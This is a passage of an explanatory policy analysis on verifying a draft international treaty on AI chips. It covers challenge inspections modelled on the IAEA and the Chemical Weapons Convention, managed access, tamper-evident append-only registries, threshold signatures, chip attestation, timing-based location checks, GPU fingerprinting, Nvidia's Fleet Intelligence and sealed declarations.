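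|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | By withholding agreement, until the Board demands access | No fixed limit | One by invitation, one refused |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | Any member state | By persuading three-quarters of the Executive Council | 108 hours after the team arrives | None known |
| Article X of the draft AI treaty | The Executive Council, on a member's request or its staff's analysis | By denying it a majority in the Executive Council | 24 hours | Not in force |

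Chip inspectors need to search people leaving a site. The chemical weapons rules exempt departing people and private cars from searches, which makes sense for tanks of nerve agent but would let staff carry chips out in their bags. The 24-hour limit suits chip inspections better than 108 hours, but even one day is too long unless monitors reach the exits first.

The voting rule is the draft's serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the Executive Council, so while the United States and China are the only members, either could veto an inspection of its own data centres. The chemical weapons rule, under which an inspection proceeds unless a large majority votes to stop it, would suit a treaty between rivals better, though either country would find it harder to accept.

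### Tips about where to look

A right to enter any building is of little use to inspectors who don't know where to look. In Iran, much of the information on where to look came from Israel, whose agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in January 2018. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019, after containers had been removed, and still found particles of processed uranium.

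In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two other sites. Iran refused, saying the requests rested on stolen or fabricated information, and did not let inspectors in until August and September. They found uranium particles at both sites. Unanswered questions about these sites led to the Board's finding of non-compliance in June 2025.

The uranium traces survived a delay of about seven months. Chips leave no such traces, so after a similar delay inspectors would probably find an empty hall with an oversized power supply and cooling pipes, which the owner could explain as a failed business. Inspectors would therefore need to act on a tip about chips within hours or days.

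The draft AI treaty would have intelligence agencies and police work together to find existing chips, combining supply-chain tracking with power monitoring, whistleblowers and other sources. An inspectorate that receives such information has to test it, since a member might invent a tip to see inside a rival's laboratory. For example, before asking for entry, it could check a report of a hidden data centre against satellite images, electricity use and imports of cooling equipment. If they supported the report, it could use that evidence to make its case to the host state without naming the government that supplied the tip.

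Inspectors should also visit some sites chosen at random. If they entered undeclared buildings only after a tip, every request would imply an accusation, and the state could work out what its rivals knew. Regular random visits would make it harder to recognise the ones prompted by intelligence. They might also keep the power to inspect in regular use, whereas special inspections have become hard to invoke because they are so rarely used.

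### Secrets, targets and managed access

States sometimes have good reasons to keep inspectors out. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, as Liechtenstein reports, and asked the agency to keep its work confidential.

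The worry about targets is reasonable. An inspector's report that a tunnel still held uranium would help anyone planning to bomb it, and governments have obtained confidential inspection files before. But Iran's argument is weaker for the sites nobody bombed. By the agency's count, the June 2025 attacks left 13 declared facilities unharmed, and in autumn 2025 Iran opened almost all of those in Tehran while the danger was much the same. It then ended the Cairo agreement in response to a resolution, which suggests it was also using access as a bargaining tool. The four Western governments argue that no technical obstacle prevents the inspectors' return (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

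AI data centres would raise similar fears. A list of the largest ones would help an enemy choose targets for air strikes, and an inspector might learn how a company connects its chips or what a military network is for. The draft treaty's designers accept the risk that verification could leak sensitive information.

The usual compromise is *managed access*, in which the host state must let inspectors see enough to settle the question but may hide anything irrelevant to it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter. Data centre staff could also cover the cabling and ban phones. A device that both sides had examined could read the chips' identities and reveal only whether they matched the register.

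The state may also offer *random selective access*, in which the inspectors choose a limited number of rooms. Consider a military site with 40 similar rooms, four of which contain undeclared chips. If the inspectors pick eight at random, the chance that they miss all four is:

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.39

They would have about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four. With 20 rooms the chance rises to about 95%, and the state still keeps half the site private. Both figures assume that nobody moves the chips after the draw, so monitors have to control the corridors and exits. If the state chose the rooms itself, the chance would be close to zero.

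A state can also use managed access to gain time. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, settled a dispute over Iraq's presidential sites by agreeing that diplomats would accompany the weapons inspectors. The arrangement respected Iraq's objections and got the inspectors into all eight sites, but by the time they arrived, in late March and April, Iraq had largely cleared out the buildings. Negotiators of a chip treaty would have to settle the procedure for each type of site in the treaty itself, because a month of talks after a challenge would make the inspection pointless.

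### Treating refusal as non-compliance

A treaty could make an unjustified refusal to admit inspectors a violation in itself, so that they would not have to prove what the site contained. The IAEA's Board can already report a state to the Security Council without such proof, but it moved slowly over Iran. After finding Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, the Board put off reporting the finding, then and at later meetings, to give Iran time to cooperate. It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after the finding.

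Twenty-three of the Board's 35 members voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, three voted against and eight abstained. Sanctions are unlikely to follow because Russia and China can veto them (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and blamed the American and Israeli attacks for the loss of access (Xinhua, 2026, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*). The attacks explain only part of the charge, because the Board's original finding came the day before the first attack and concerned older undeclared sites.

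A cheater could put chips to use in much less time than the Board took to act, so a chip treaty would need consequences that start without a vote. The registry could mark a site's chips as unverified as soon as a deadline passed. If the refusal lasted two weeks, member states could stop selling chips to that country, and only a vote could restart the sales. This would be the opposite of the procedure in Vienna, where a majority has to agree before anything happens.

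The rule would need an exception for war and disaster. A government should not face penalties because inspectors cannot safely visit a city under bombardment, although the chips there would still be unverified. The treaty body, not the host state, would have to decide when the danger had passed, and could ask for access to safer sites in the meantime.

Cutting off sales would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but far less on the United States or China. If either refused to admit inspectors, the other's main response would be to stop observing the limits itself. It would have to decide without knowing whether the refusal hid a violation or only a military secret.

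## Signed and replicated records: what technology can take out of the host state's hands

A government that keeps inspectors out may also want to rewrite the records of what they saw on earlier visits. Cryptography can stop it from doing so unnoticed, provided that other governments hold copies of the same registry. Other techniques let an outside checker query the chips without relying on the host state's officials, but none of these tools can give inspectors physical access to a building.

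### A log that no single state can rewrite

Everyone who writes to such a registry has two linked numbers called *keys*, a private key they keep secret and a public key they publish. Software uses the private key to compute a *signature* for an entry, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the entry's exact text. If a ministry changes a manufacturer's entry from 1,000 chips to 900, the signature no longer matches, and the ministry cannot produce a new one without the manufacturer's private key.

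Signatures alone would not stop someone from deleting an entry, or an operator from replacing its own old entry with a newly signed one. In an *append-only log*, nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. The log uses a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, but a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

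The log combines these codes, or hashes, in a tree. For four entries, with H as the hash function:

h1 = H(entry 1), and likewise h2, h3 and h4

h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4)

root = H(h12, h34)

The *root* is a summary value for the whole log. Suppose entry 3 records that a chip is running in a data centre, and the host state later changes the entry to record the chip as scrapped by the operator. The table uses invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer).

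| Hash | Original log | After the change to entry 3 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | a41c | a41c |
| h2 | 09be | 09be |
| h3 | 5d72 | e816 |
| h4 | c3f0 | c3f0 |
| h12 | 71aa | 71aa |
| h34 | 2e49 | b05d |
| Root | f683 | 1c97 |

A foreign government that had kept only the code f683 would know that someone had altered the log. If it had kept a full copy, it could trace the mismatch from the root to h34 and then to h3, which identifies the altered entry.

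The root also changes when someone adds an entry honestly. If the log grows from four entries to eight, the new root is:

new root = H(old root, h5678)

Here h5678 summarises the four new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can repeat this calculation and confirm that the first four entries are still there, unchanged. To correct an honest mistake, a clerk adds a new entry that refers to the old one, and both stay in the log.

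In a shared registry, an entry would go through four steps:

1. The exporter, operator or inspector writes the entry and signs it.
2. The registry's server checks the signature and returns a signed, dated receipt.
3. At a fixed interval, perhaps every hour, the server adds the new entries and publishes a signed root.
4. Servers in several countries copy the new entries, recalculate the root and compare results.

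The sender can use the receipt to prove that the server left an entry out. Comparing roots catches a keeper who shows one log to the host state and a different one to its rival. If each government also signs the roots it accepts, it cannot later disown a register it accepted, which settles a question that the draft AI treaty leaves open. The method needs only one copy-holder that the host state does not control and that will report discrepancies.

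### Certificate Transparency, and a limit it reveals

The web has used logs like this for more than a decade. When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a *certificate*, a statement signed by a company called a certificate authority that the site's key belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs, and published its specification in 2013. Google's Chrome browser has required authorities to log new certificates since 2018.

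In September 2015 Google found that the logs contained a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had issued it during internal tests. The certificate had a valid signature from a recognised authority, so nothing in the log showed that it was false, and Google could tell only because it knew which certificates it had requested.

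A chip registry would have fewer readers who could recognise a false entry. A manufacturer would recognise a sale it had never made, but an append-only log can only show whether someone has changed a record, not whether the record was true when it was entered. If a ministry reports 300 working chips as burnt out, the false entry gets a valid signature and a correct date, and every copy abroad matches it.

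The ministry still cannot change its account after learning what the inspectors know. If the chips are found later, the log shows whose key signed the certificate.

### Two keys out of three

Software can enforce the countersignature rule for closing entries. Under *threshold approval*, a change needs signatures from at least *k* of *n* key-holders, and every copy of the registry rejects a change with fewer. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, similarly requires at least three of seven outside volunteers to take part before its staff can use the master key for the domain name system.

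Suppose the host state, a rival state and an international body hold one key each.

| Situation | Any two of three must sign | All three must sign |
|---|---|---|
| The host state wants to close a false entry | It must deceive or corrupt one outsider | It must deceive or corrupt both |
| The rival and the body want to close an entry against the host state's wishes | They can | The host state can block them |
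| The rival refuses to sign an honest closure | The host state and the body can go ahead | The closure stalls |
| The body loses its key | The two states can act if they agree | Nobody can close anything until the body has a new key |

Some made-up probabilities show how large the trade-off is. If the host state wants to close a false entry, and each outsider has an independent 10% chance of wrongly signing, its chance of success is:

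two of three: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

three of three: 0.1² = 1%

Now take an honest closure, and suppose each of the three has a 5% chance of failing to sign in time. The chance that the closure stalls is:

two of three: (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

three of three: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

A rival's refusals would not be random, since it might sign nothing. That deadlock would leave dead chips on an honest state's account, which is unfair but hides nothing as long as the state keeps the remains for inspectors. Collusion does more damage because it removes working chips from the count.

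One compromise is to require the international body's signature plus that of either the host state or its rival. With the same figures, a false closure would succeed 10% of the time and an honest one would stall about 5% of the time. The two states could not collude to pass each other's false entries without the body, though the body would become a more valuable target for bribery. The United States and China would probably insist on all three signatures, because neither would let the other and an international staff close entries in its register over its objection.

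Those who submit entries to the log should not need anyone else's approval. Otherwise a state could keep out an exporter's report or an inspector's finding by refusing to sign it.

### Reports straight from the chips

Attestation can replace some of the operator's reports. An outside checker sends a chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its own key, and the checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old reply. A valid reply shows that a device with that key was switched on and connected, but not where it was. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for location checks over mobile networks, points out that Nvidia's attestation covers a chip's firmware and security mode but not its location.

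Attestation would have helped against a deception that American prosecutors alleged this year, because a replica server without a working chip cannot sign anything. Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, while one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

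The checker can test a chip's recorded location by timing its replies, as in the export-control schemes described earlier, and can learn more by timing them from several *landmarks*, servers at known places. Suppose the register lists a chip in a certain city. A landmark in that city gets a reply after 14 milliseconds, so the chip is within 1,400 km, which is consistent with the register. But a second landmark, 1,500 km from the city, gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, so the chip is within 400 km of that landmark. The chip is therefore at least 1,100 km from the city, and the entry is wrong.

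*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this kind of result a location "alibi". Its design hashes the timing data together with details of the server, so nobody can alter the measurements later without detection. A registry could log the same hash. The landmarks also need checking. One of the 169 that replied in the paper's data gave a physically impossible time because its operator had listed it in the wrong place.

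Response times usually locate a chip only to within a country, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), but a landmark server very close to the chip can be far more precise. A treaty body could therefore install its own sealed server in each declared data centre. Moving a chip ten miles away would add at least 0.16 milliseconds to the round trip, which the server could detect if the chips' response times were steady enough. But the host state would have to let the treaty body install the server and keep it running, and it could withdraw that consent at the same time as it cancelled the inspectors' visas.

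Both attestation and timing assume that each chip's secret key stays inside the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access and specialised equipment might extract the key, and another device could then reply in the missing chip's place. A smuggler would probably find this difficult, but a state has laboratories and as much time with the chips as it wants. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore call for protection against attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors".

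Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. Before a chip is sold, someone would record its results for many secret starting numbers, and a checker could later ask for one of those results. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the method identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run and every time from the better of two runs.

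A national registry would need the technique to work on tens of thousands of chips, after years of use and at different temperatures, and the researchers have not yet shown that. Variation in run time is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to 2,900 km in the location calculation.

| Method | What a valid reply proves | What it assumes about the host state | Status in late 2026 |
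|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A device with the chip's key was running | It has not extracted the key | In commercial use on recent Nvidia chips |
| Signal timing | That device was within a certain distance of a landmark | It has not extracted the key, and lets messages through | Early use for export control |
| Fingerprinting | The same physical chip replied | It cannot imitate the chip quickly enough | Trial on 24 chips |
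| Tamper-proof enclosure around the chip and its key | The key is still in the chip it belongs to | It cannot open the enclosure undetected | Designs only |

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the enclosure would take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Someone would have to find those chips first, partly through owners' reports, so a state that wanted to hide a chip could avoid bringing it in to be fitted.

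Researchers have mostly assessed how well these methods work against smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald rate timing checks as highly effective but still novel. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology assessed whether five kinds of location check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Tavenner reports that only signal timing and physical inspection met all four criteria. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. In their 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne estimated that setting up a timing system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million, and they recommended combining it with a central chip registry.

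A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be in a crate, it may have failed, or the government may have cut the connection. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing as a first check and send inspectors when something looked wrong, but inspections work only while the host state admits the inspectors. A valid location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

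### Who receives Nvidia's tracking data

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest existing system to a registry that takes reports from chips. A small program on the operator's servers sends data about each GPU to Nvidia's cloud. The chips sign their evidence using certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and an Nvidia service compares it with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on request. The operator sees the results on a page Nvidia hosts and can download reports. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the system uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

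The data therefore goes from the operator to an American company. Some of it then reaches the US Commerce Department through the audits mentioned in Nvidia's announcement of 30 November. The host state has no formal part in this.

The program's code is public, so a suspicious operator can check what it collects, and Nvidia describes it as read-only. The system monitors Hopper chips, including the H100, but offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

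Fleet Intelligence has become less voluntary within a year. In December 2025, Nvidia presented it as an optional service that customers would install themselves. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. The wider requirement for neoclouds outside the United States followed on 30 November.

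### Keys held by the supplier

Nvidia controls the certificates that mark its chips as genuine. It could refuse to help a registry, or it could certify a device as a chip that it is not. There is no sign that it has issued such a false certificate, but the United States government could pressure it. For chips in a third country, attestation therefore replaces trust in the host state with trust in the supplier state. For Nvidia chips in the United States, the host and supplier are the same state, so China would have no more reason to trust the certificates than American export records. Washington would have the same problem with Chinese-made chips in China.

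An append-only log could reduce this dependence. Treaty monitors could watch the manufacturer enter each new chip's public key in the shared log as the chip left the packaging plant. If the manufacturer later created an identity for an extra device, that identity would be missing from the log or entered suspiciously late. The treaty body could also check attestations on its own servers, using expected values that the manufacturer had to supply. Neither step would reveal a hidden function built into the chip.

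China's complaint about the H20 concerned remote shutdown as well as tracking. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), China's internet regulator said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that the chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia, which denied building in any backdoors, argued that hackers could exploit such features, according to *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In its December 2025 announcement, the company also denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware.

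The Chinese accusation rested on what others had said rather than on a published test of the chips. But some researchers want to combine tracking with remote control. *5G CATS* would build enforcement against non-compliant chips into the system, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss deactivating chips that turn up in countries under export controls. A registry would be easier to accept if the treaty banned any link between reporting a chip and disabling it, and if both sides could examine the hardware and software for such a link.

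### Sealed declarations

The logs of Certificate Transparency are open to everyone, but a full list of a country's AI chips would help spies and military planners. A *sealed declaration* lets a state commit to the list without showing it. For each chip, the state hashes the entry together with a secret random number:

sealed entry = H(entry, random number)

The random number prevents outsiders from finding a location by hashing likely ones until one matches. The state combines the sealed entries in a tree and hands over only the root and the number of entries. After that, it cannot change the list without changing the root.

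At a military site with 10,000 chips, the inspectors would choose 60 positions in the list at random, and the state would open those by supplying each entry, its random number and the 14 or so hashes that connect it to the root. The inspectors would check the arithmetic and then find the 60 chips. If 500 entries were false, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one, the same as with an open list, but the other 9,940 entries would stay sealed. If the state refused to open an entry, the treaty would have to count that entry as false.

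Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a similar "cryptographic escrow" in 2019 for North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea would commit to a complete declaration at the start and open it in stages as negotiations progressed. A chip agreement could work the same way, so that a government would not have to reveal the location of every data centre before it trusted the other side. This would partly answer Iran's objection that attackers can use inspection files to choose bombing targets.

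While entries are sealed, nobody can match them against an exporter's records or notice that a state has listed the same chip at two sites. One solution is to make these comparisons on a computer that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for calculations on secret data, which they consider achievable within a few years of serious effort. Such a centre could compare two sealed lists and release only the number of duplicates.

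Chips could also reveal less about where they are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a secure device that would measure its own location and report only that it was in a permitted area. That would suit a rule about countries or regions, but not one that tied each chip to a particular building.

### Copies on protected ground abroad

The copies of a replicated log need to be kept somewhere safe. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and runs most of its public services online, has kept backups of important state databases, including its population, land and business registers, in a *data embassy* in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in June 2017. The servers are in a Luxembourg data centre rather than in Estonia's diplomatic mission, so the two countries needed a separate treaty to protect them. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter the premises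 without Estonia's permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search and seizure.

Estonia keeps its copy abroad so that the state can keep running if an invader or a cyberattack disables the systems at home, and it controls that copy and could alter it. A chip registry would use foreign copies to protect its records from the host state, so the treaty body would have to control them. It could rent protected space in two or three countries that belonged to different alliances, and each copy would check the roots published by the others.

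A country that gave a copy of the registry immunity could still cut the server's power or network connection during a dispute. If copies were also held elsewhere, the country could interrupt that server but not erase the record.
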